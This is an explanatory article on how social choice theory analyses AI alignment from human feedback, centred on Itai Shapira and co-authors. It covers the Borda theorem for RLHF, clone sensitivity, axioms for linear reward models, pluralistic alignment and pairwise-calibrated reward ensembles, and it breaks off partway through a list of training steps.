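# Itai Shapira and the debate over social choice theory in AI alignment

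## How does training an AI on human feedback combine conflicting preferences?

Itai Shapira is a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision. Shapira's undated personal website lists graduate study under the Harvard professor Ariel Procaccia, four earlier years in quantitative finance, and a 2023 working paper on "generative social choice", in which a language model writes statements that represent the views of a group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Shapira as corresponding author, still listed Shapira's affiliation as Harvard in June 2026. Procaccia, a frequent co-author, is also a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

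Much of Shapira's recent joint work concerns AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Companies pursue alignment partly by asking people which of two answers from a language model is better, and people often disagree. Shapira and co-authors argue that training on these judgments settles the disagreement by a definite rule, even if nobody chose one, and that researchers can use voting theory to identify the rule and its faults.

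### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. People called annotators read a prompt and two answers and say which they prefer. Developers ask for comparisons because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function r that gives each answer to a prompt a single numerical score. The standard statistical tool for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. In this model the chance that answer y beats answer z depends only on the difference of their scores:

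P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. To fit the scores, a computer minimises the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison adds almost nothing to this loss when the winner's score is far above the loser's. When the loser's score is higher, the amount it adds grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

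Finally, developers adjust the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. They train it to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from the original model. If this optimisation works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. When β is large, a small difference in score shifts a lot of probability from one answer to another.

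### One truth with noise, or many opinions

If annotators split 70 to 30 over a pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry model converts the split into a score gap of about 0.85. The same split could come from a hundred people who would each pick the first answer seven times in ten, or from seventy who would always pick it and thirty who never would. Training pools the comparisons without identifying the annotators, so the reward model gets the same data either way.

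The first reading has a long history. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) connects this kind of fitting to earlier work that treats each person's judgment as a noisy estimate of a common truth. That seems sensible for a question with a right answer. The paper objects to it for questions on which people differ because they hold different values or priorities, since there may be no common truth to recover. For those questions, it proposes judging a method by axioms, which are properties that a fair or sensible aggregation rule ought to have.

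Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the problem more generally, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't included in the reward model's input. Hidden context can include an annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. For example, one Anthropic dataset combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, so a single reward model has to trade off the two goals even if every annotator has the same values.

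Their leading example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, because the comparisons record which answer each user preferred but not how much was at stake for them. Most users gain a little, while the students who need the grant lose a lot.

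A better fitting method cannot fully repair that loss. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data, any method's scores can be arbitrarily far from the average of the annotators' true scores. An annotator who strongly prefers an answer picks it nearly every time, and so does one who prefers it ten times as strongly, so their choices barely reveal the difference. Part of the problem is therefore the kind of data developers collect, whatever rule they apply to it.

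Training still combines preferences by some rule. It gives each answer one score, which produces one ranking of the answers, and a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking is in effect a voting rule. Nick Arnosti and Sam Taggart, who introduced the survey in SIGecom Exchanges (2026), a newsletter for researchers in economics and computation, called the process "voting in disguise". This step of the argument is hard to dispute, since it assumes only that people really disagree and that each answer gets a single score. Whether the rule is a bad one depends on which rule training applies.

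### The Borda theorem

Under idealised conditions, training on human feedback combines preferences using the Borda count. With m options, a voter's first choice earns m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero. Dividing an option's total by the maximum possible gives its win rate, which is how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The theorem concerns a single prompt. It assumes that the data give the exact share of annotators who prefer one answer to the other for every pair, and that each answer can take any score, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the answers by Borda count.

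The proof is short. At the minimum, no small change in an answer's score lowers the loss, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and average over the rivals z in proportion to how often they appear in comparisons. The zero-derivative condition becomes

average of P(y ≻ z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The right side is the win rate that the fitted scores imply, which depends on y only through r(y) and always rises when r(y) rises. So an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and vice versa.

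The proof doesn't require Bradley–Terry to describe the annotators correctly, so the order follows even if they hold opposite views. The theorem does require the loss to have a minimum at finite scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee one by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the data came from a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Anderson and three co-authors stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. Shapira's group builds on the result and does not claim to have discovered it.

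The order also carries over to the policy. Under perfect optimisation, answers with higher Borda counts gain more probability relative to the starting model. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, derives a similar link for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The argument establishes only the order, though the chapter claims that the gain is proportional to the Borda count. The chapter also warns that the "randomly drawn alternative" comes from whatever pool of answers the developers compare, so a pool with too many long or controversial answers amounts to a different voting rule.

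### An illustration with three answers

In an invented example, 55 of 100 annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Developers compare all pairs equally often. Only differences between scores matter, so A's score can be set to zero.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
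| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | about 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | about −0.99 |

B ranks first, although A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. The fitted scores imply that A beats B only 37% of the time, rather than 55%, because B's perfect record against C raises B's score. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that wins every head-to-head contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select a Condorcet winner among the known faults of Borda that bear on RLHF.

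Policy training then widens the gap. If the starting model gives each answer a probability of one third, training with a β of 1 raises B to about 55% and leaves A at 33%. With a β of 5, it raises B to about 93% and lowers A to under 7%.

Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable. Nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A defender of Borda could argue that the minority may care more, since the 45 rank B two places above A, while the 55 rank A only one place above B.

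That defence depends entirely on C. Without C, A wins with a lead of about 0.20, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A or B. Any acceptable rule must depend to some extent on third options. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair without regard to the other options, unless it follows one voter. Borda fails the last of these conditions because, as *Aggregation* explains, its ranking of a pair can also depend on how many options each voter places between the two.

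Routine data cleaning can change which option wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Here A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the same 100 people's votes now select A.

### Near-duplicate answers

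Suppose C is a slightly worse copy of B, such as the same text with one clumsy sentence. Adding C to the pool moves B ahead of A, even though it gives developers no new information about the choice between A and B. Voting theorists call such options clones, and Borda is notoriously sensitive to them. Arrow's theorem does not make this fault unavoidable, because some voting rules are unaffected by clones. Language models produce many clones, since many of their answers to a prompt repeat the same few ideas in different words.

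Clones can also change the ranking when annotators find them equally good. If one exact copy of A is added to the three distinct answers, and annotators split evenly between the two versions, B's lead over A shrinks from 0.53 to about 0.32. With nine versions of A in the pool, A overtakes B. Each copy adds another comparison that B narrowly loses, and B's easy win over C counts for less.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard fitting has this weakness: it is not robust to approximate clones. They call a method robust if adding a close enough copy of an existing answer changes the fitted scores by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two copies nearly equal scores.

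As a remedy, they weight each answer by how unusual it is. They treat answers as points in a space, and each answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. Three answers at corners of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth is added right beside the third, those two split that corner's region, and the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison between two answers counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

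Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted version is robust, provided that each annotator's scores vary smoothly across the space, so that near-identical answers get nearly equal scores. In the invented example, the weighting would cancel the effect of the nine versions of A. It would not undo the effect of the slightly worse copy of B, because all 100 annotators prefer B to its copy, and the proof assumes that such unanimity does not occur between near-identical answers. Designers also have to decide which answers count as close, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only for the chosen way of placing answers in a space.

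The experimental evidence is one small synthetic study. Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average score on the original data, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores both times. The study demonstrates the mechanism but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't measure how common it is. They doubt that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would fall into such sharp categories.

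### Who is asked, in what form, and by which rule

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) was the broadest early statement of the case for applying social choice theory to AI alignment. Its twelve authors, who included computer scientists and philosophers but not Shapira, drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley and presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They asked who should give feedback, in what form, and by which rule developers should combine it.

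On the first question, they observed that developers had recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggested using research on citizens' assemblies to find a group that represents everyone the system affects. As for form, they said feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. A free-text comment meets the first two conditions but was hard to train on at the time, so they sketched a model that would translate comments into ratings.

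In one of their examples, Borda count, instant runoff and a method called ranked pairs each produce a different winner from the same 23 ballots over three options. Rules also differ in how well they withstand tactical voting. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system averages ratings, the third person can report 0 and lower the result from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6 whatever the third person reports.

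Conitzer and colleagues proposed making the rule for combining preferences explicit, in an approach they called reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In one version, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a chosen voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and a formula combines the predictions for a representative population.

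They did not show that either version works better than ordinary RLHF. Their position paper has no new theorems or experiments and does not settle on a rule. It also leaves open whether democratic norms such as equal votes should apply, since developers might have reason to give experienced annotators more weight.

Shapira was already working on the subject with Ge and other colleagues. They date their axioms paper to September 2023 through May 2024 and describe the work of Conitzer's group as concurrent. They welcome that work as conceptual support but note that it has no technical results. Their own paper has several, including a proof that a reward model fitted in the standard way can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second, if the model has to compute its scores from shared features of the answers.

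The 2026 survey is the group's fullest statement, and in it Halpern and colleagues describe three contributions of social choice to alignment. Social choice identifies the aggregation rules inside methods such as RLHF and DPO, as the Borda theorem does. It supplies axioms that show where those rules fail. It also offers many well-studied alternatives, which designers can use when they collect feedback, combine it or train the policy.

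## What did Shapira and co-authors prove about standard reward learning?

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can take any score. A working reward model can't set each score independently, because it must also score answers that nobody has compared. It computes every score from features of the answer, using the same adjustable numbers for all answers, so raising one score usually changes others. Ge, Shapira and five colleagues worked out how this affects the combined ranking. Their axioms paper was a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

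### Linear social choice

The simplest model with shared numbers is a weighted sum. Each answer has d known features, x₁ to x_d, the reward model has d weights, θ₁ to θ_d, and the score is

r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Some developers build a reward model by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, treating the numbers that the rest of it produces for an answer as fixed features (an embedding), and fitting only the weights used to add those features into a score. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum, with weights that the developers never see. The task, which they call linear social choice, is to combine the annotators' rankings into one ranking that some set of weights can produce.

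A ranking is feasible if some weights produce it without ties, and most rankings are not feasible. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight reverses the order, so four of the six possible rankings are infeasible. With two features and ten answers, at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are feasible. Ordinary voting rules may return any ranking, so nearly all of these rules need changes before they work here.

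Ge and colleagues test rules against two main axioms. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that if every annotator ranks y above z, the combined ranking does too. Every standard voting rule satisfies it when all rankings are feasible. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rule returns that ranking. This axiom does not apply if the majorities form a cycle or if the ranking they imply is infeasible.

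### The theorem and a worked counterexample

Standard fitting chooses the weights that minimise a total penalty. Write n(y ≻ z) for the number of annotators who prefer y to z. The total, over all ordered pairs of answers, is

sum of n(y ≻ z) · ℓ(r(z) − r(y))

The loss function ℓ sets the penalty for each comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Theorem 3.1 of the paper requires that some score gap get a smaller penalty than a tie, and that ℓ be either strictly convex (its slope keeps increasing) or convex and never decreasing. Every rule that uses such a loss function fails both axioms. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry fitting, exponential loss and hinge loss, which are most of the penalties anyone would think to use.

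A method fails an axiom if at least one set of answers and annotators produces a violation. The theorem doesn't show how often violations occur.

The following example illustrates the paper's proof with specific numbers. Three answers have the features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Each has a near-duplicate, with a′ and b′ a small distance e to the left of a and b, and c′ at (−e, e/2). Three quarters of the annotators have the weights (1, 4) and the other quarter have (−1, 0). The table uses e = 0.1.

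| Answer | Features | Score for the 75% | Score for the 25% | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.65 | 1.44 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both groups prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair. Bradley–Terry fitting gives weights of about (0.71, 0.08), which rank c above c′, violating unanimity. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 75% group's ranking is feasible and matches the majority preference on every pair, but fitting returns a different ranking.

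The fitted weights depend almost entirely on a, b and c. With only those three answers, the loss is lowest when b's score is halfway between the other two. If b scores s and a scores 2s, setting the derivative to zero gives σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.5, so s is about 0.756 and the weights are (0.756, 0). With the near-duplicates added, the fitted weights stay close to these values and approach them as e shrinks. At (0.756, 0), c′ scores −0.756e, which is negative however small e is.

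(The published proof gives the majority the weights (1, 1), which would rank c above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it establishes the theorem. The weights (1, 4) do that here.)

Unanimous support for c′ counts for little because the features of c and c′ barely differ, so their scores barely differ either. Ranking them in the wrong order gives a penalty of 0.73 per annotator, only slightly more than the 0.69 for a tie. Twelve of the 15 pairs match answers from different clusters, with features at least eight times as far apart as those of c and c′. To rank c′ first, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would worsen the fit on the other pairs.

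Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that if everyone shared the majority's view, developers could multiply the weights (1, 4) by ever larger numbers and bring the penalty on every pair close to zero. But when a quarter of the annotators hold the opposite opinion, large score gaps add a large penalty. This in effect limits the size of the weights, which then mostly fit comparisons that are common or that involve large feature differences. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that four answers are enough for a violation. Three answers that don't lie on a line are too few, because two weights can then produce any score differences among them.

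The same reasoning explains why the result is compatible with the Borda theorem. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must have the higher average win rate. In the table, c′ has 0.40 and c has 0.20, so Bradley–Terry fitting would rank c′ above c if each answer could take its own score. The shared weights cause the unanimity failure. However, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate pairwise majority consistency even when each answer has its own score. In the earlier example with 55 and 45 annotators, majorities ranked A over B over C, but B got the highest reward.

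Halpern and colleagues accept the objection that large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, but say that unanimity matters as a minimum standard because a method that violates it ignores the strongest agreement that data can contain. Hollender and Kraiczy offer a setting in which unanimity should be more common, where the "voters" are a few written principles like those Anthropic uses in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a list of rules. In that setting, a unanimity failure means that an answer can earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

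### Why majority labels are not enough

One repair is to count each pair once, in the direction the majority chose, whether the majority was 51% or 100%. Ge and colleagues proved that this restores pairwise majority consistency for any loss that never decreases and assigns some gap a smaller penalty than a tie (Theorem 3.6). If a feasible ranking agrees with every majority, developers can bring the total penalty as close as they like to its minimum by multiplying the ranking's weights by a large enough number. Any other ranking reverses at least one pair, and the penalty for that pair alone is at least as large as for a tie. In the worked example, large multiples of (1, 4) now win, and c′ moves back above c.

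Theorem 3.7 shows that every linear rule that depends only on majority directions violates unanimity, or Pareto optimality, for some set of annotators. In ordinary voting, the Copeland rule also uses only majority directions, but it satisfies unanimity when all rankings are available.

The proof uses nine answers, each with four features. Eight of them have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth, w, has the value 0.2 for all four features and beats each of the others in a majority vote. No linear rule can rank w first, because w's score is at most 0.8 times the largest absolute value among the weights, and one of the other eight answers scores exactly that largest absolute value.

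Ge and colleagues then built several groups of five annotators. All the groups have the same majority direction on every pair, but for each rival there is a group in which all five annotators prefer w to that rival. A rule that uses only majority directions returns the same ranking for every group, so whichever rival it places above w, it overrides a unanimous preference in one of them. Developers who reduce the votes on each pair to a single label lose the information about whether the majority was unanimous.

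### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

The group's own rule keeps a record of unanimous preferences. Its name is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. For each pair of answers, record which one the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous.
2. Give each answer its Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.
3. Go through the answers from the highest Copeland score down. For each, test whether some weights rank it first and respect every unanimous preference. The first answer to pass takes first place.
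4. Fill second place in the same way with first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

Each test is a linear program, a routine computation that looks for numbers satisfying a list of linear inequalities. The inequalities are r(y) ≥ r(z) + 1 for every pair whose order is already settled. The 1 rules out ties, and any other positive number would work too, because the weights can be scaled up. Six answers need at most 21 tests and a thousand need at most 500,500, so the maximum number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. In the worked example, every test succeeds at the first attempt, and the rule returns the 75% group's ranking.

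Ge and colleagues proved that the rule has four properties. It satisfies Pareto optimality by construction. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency because Copeland scores reproduce the majority ranking whenever one exists. It is majority consistent, so an answer that more than half of the annotators rank first comes first. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, so the winning answer still wins if an annotator moves it up.

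Ranking answers by Copeland score can also violate separability, the reasonable requirement that if two groups of annotators separately produce the same ranking, the combined group should produce it too. In the paper's counterexample, answer a beats answer b on Copeland score by 5 to 4 in a group of five annotators and by 6 to 5 in a group of three, but b leads by 6 to 5 when the groups merge. A linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the feasible ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with annotators, satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency but fails unanimity and majority consistency. Forcing it to respect unanimous preferences makes it lose separability.

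The practical demands are probably the larger obstacle. The rule needs only majority directions and unanimous pairs, not complete rankings from annotators, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples or fitting weights to each annotator's choices. But a sample can't establish that the whole population agrees, only that it doesn't, and one careless click is enough to remove a constraint.

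The guarantees also depend on the assumption that every annotator's own ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing. They propose a single linear program that adds a separate correction to each answer's weighted sum and keeps the corrections as small as possible. This satisfies both axioms on any data. But corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a new answer gets only its weighted sum, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

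### Does a more flexible reward model solve the problem?

Developers often train a reward model's features along with its weights, so most reward models are not weighted sums of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case. A more flexible model might be able to match the unanimous preference without fitting the other comparisons less well.

Hollender and Kraiczy tested this idea on two broader classes of reward model, still with fixed features and annotators who rank by weighted sums. Their results cover strictly convex losses that are bounded below and increase at a tie, including Bradley–Terry. Both axioms can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with two features and three annotators. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under a suitable limit on the size of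 the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

The proofs first fix the model's flexibility and then construct a dataset on which the model violates unanimity. More flexible models require larger datasets. The construction uses four answers for a linear model, eight for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. For any given set of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each answer any score, and the Borda theorem would apply again. The results therefore show that no fixed amount of flexibility within these classes guarantees unanimity, but not that a large reward model fails on its developers' actual data.

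Training the features introduces a tradeoff. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) found that richer features capture more of people's preferences but also expose more majority cycles, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

Hollender and Kraiczy also found a repair in the data that leaves standard training in place. The difference between two answers' features gives their comparison a direction and a length in feature space. They proved that fitting a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, provided that at least two annotators have different directions of preference. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody compared.

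Equal lengths are easy to achieve, since developers can rescale each difference before computing the loss. In the worked example, this step alone puts c′ back above c, because the unanimous pair then counts as much as any other. In general, though, the theorem requires both equal lengths and even coverage of directions, and covering directions evenly doesn't protect unanimity if lengths vary. Achieving even coverage may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet have a bound on how many. For an embedding with hundreds of features, the number could be very large.

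Pairwise majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of annotators prefer one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward model to adopt the 51% group's direction exactly, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the outcome. Many people would prefer something in between. The same doubt applies to the 2024 paper, so the unanimity failure is the more serious of its two negative findings.

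Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and say their goal was to provide a framework for comparing RLHF methods, not to "outperform" existing ones. Their axioms concern only the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the gaps between them. Leximax Copeland doesn't fix the size of those gaps, since doubling all the weights doubles the gaps without changing the ranking. The trained policy also depends on the starting model. If that model produces z ten times as often as y, and y's reward is 0.5 higher, training with a β of 1 still leaves z about six times as likely as y, even if every annotator prefers y.

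## What could replace a single reward when people disagree?

Every rule discussed so far returns a single ranking of the answers. Even when people split 70–30, one answer ranks first, and strong training makes the model give that answer almost every time. Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve the disagreement in the trained system.

### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an early remedy, distributional preference learning, in their 2023 paper applying the Borda theorem to RLHF. The reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, the unrecorded influences on annotators' choices.

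One version describes each answer's distribution by a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The chance that answer y beats answer z is then the chance that a random draw from y's distribution exceeds a random draw from z's:

P(y beats z) = Φ((μ_y − μ_z) / √(s_y² + s_z²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each score on a fixed, evenly spaced list. Training adjusts the distributions to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. More data may not narrow the distributions, because their spread represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

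The main experiment tested whether mixing helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset made reward models vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers compared the scores of one safe and one harmful answer. The reward models were versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B, according to *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), which reused one of them.

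| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

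Using distributions alone made the problem worse. The improvement came from a cautious rule that ranks each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes answers that score very badly on either goal. The method also detected, without task labels, that the data mixed two goals. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

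The experiment tested which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave. The cautious rule also works better for safety than for disputes about values, because it gives any small group that strongly dislikes an answer something close to a veto.

Another weakness is that the formula treats the two answers' scores as independent. Suppose half the annotators score two answers at 10 and 9, and the other half score them at −9 and −10. Everyone prefers the first answer, but if the scores are drawn independently, it wins only 75% of the time. The method can show that an answer is controversial, but not which opinions are held by the same people.

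### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Even if a system preserves people's disagreement, its designers still have to decide what to show a user. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three forms of pluralism. Suppose a user asks "Should our city close its centre to cars?", and 60% of residents say yes and 40% say no.

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers together: the case for closing the centre, the case against, and perhaps a compromise such as closing it at weekends. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
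- A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone has specified. Asked to reason as a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries, it might oppose the closure.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population does. Over 100 separate conversations, it would say yes about 60 times.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton form for advice, the steerable form for customisation and the distributional form for simulating surveys. Each depends on a decision that no algorithm can make. For the Overton form, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and too wide a range creates false balance. The steerable form requires a choice of permitted perspectives, which can turn into stereotypes. The distributional form requires a choice of population to imitate, and that population's common opinions may be harmful. A single model may not be able to satisfy all three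 definitions.

They also found that the alignment training of the time reduced distributional pluralism. They compared people's answers to multiple-choice questions with models' answers before and after the training. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the statistical distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero is a perfect match. The distance rose in every comparison except one, which involved GPT-3 and a personality test.

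Overton pluralism may need less change to current practice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a suggestion that ordinary alignment is compatible with it, because long answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model directly for Overton pluralism.

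### Pairwise calibration

Shapira's group proposed a more literal way to preserve disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with a small weighted set of them, called an ensemble. Each function is then used to train a separate policy.

An ensemble of reward functions gives each function a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any two answers y and z to a prompt, let p be the share of annotators who prefer y, and let q be the total weight of the reward functions that score y above z. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if q equals p for every prompt and every pair of answers. Its calibration error is the average of (q − p)² over prompts and over pairs of answers that the starting model would produce.

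When people split 70–30 between two answers, a single reward function that counts only as a vote for one answer has q equal to 1 or 0. Setting q to 1 gives the smaller error, (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two reward functions that rank the answers in opposite orders, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, together have no error.

A Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.85 also implies a 70% chance, so one reward model can match this pair if its scores are treated as probabilities. But it can't always match several pairs at once. In the earlier example with 55 and 45 annotators, the best single ranking of A, B and C has an average squared error of 0.135 over the three pairs, and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores have an error of about 0.032. Two reward functions with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 again have no error.

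### What the four theorems guarantee

A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, because it could include every annotator's own reward function. For one prompt with m answers, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions are enough, or 46 for ten answers. Theorem 1 shows that finding them is computationally hard even when the exact vote shares are known. An efficient method could also decide whether a given table of percentages can come from any mixture of consistent rankings. That problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm for it exists.

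Approximate calibration needs far fewer reward functions. Theorem 2 shows that about 1/(4ε) of them can achieve an error of ε, however many annotators, prompts and answers there are. The proof samples annotators much as an opinion poll samples voters. If k randomly chosen annotators contribute their reward functions with equal weight, the sample's vote share on each pair has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the vote share among all annotators. This is at most 1/(4k), and at least one such sample must do as well as the average. An error of 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points, therefore takes at most 25 reward functions. The proof doesn't show how to find them, since developers never see anyone's complete reward function.

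Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward function in the ensemble disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair. They call a function an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate, plus (β + 1)√ε. By Theorem 3, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and the error stays below (√ε + 1/(β − 1))² if developers remove them.

This guarantee is weak for divided populations. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 11, removing the outliers leaves an error of at most 0.012. But if even the best reward function disagrees with annotators 16% of the time, the threshold for an outlier is above 100%, so nothing qualifies.

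Theorem 4 shows that, with enough comparisons, an ensemble's error on a sample approximates its error on the population plus a constant. The constant arises because a few votes give only a noisy estimate of p. With four votes on a 70–30 question, for example, even a perfect ensemble appears to have an error of about 0.05. The constant is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't affect which one looks best. Larger ensembles and more flexible reward functions require more comparisons. For eight weighted sums of 4,096 features, the bound is uninformative without at least tens of millions of comparisons, and the experiments used far fewer.

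### Training and experiments

Since exact calibration is intractable, the group builds the ensemble one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares on each pair, instead of a single majority label.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current share q from the observed share p, and train another reward model to fit the difference.
3. Add it to the ensemble, recalculate all the weights to minimise the error, and return to step 2.

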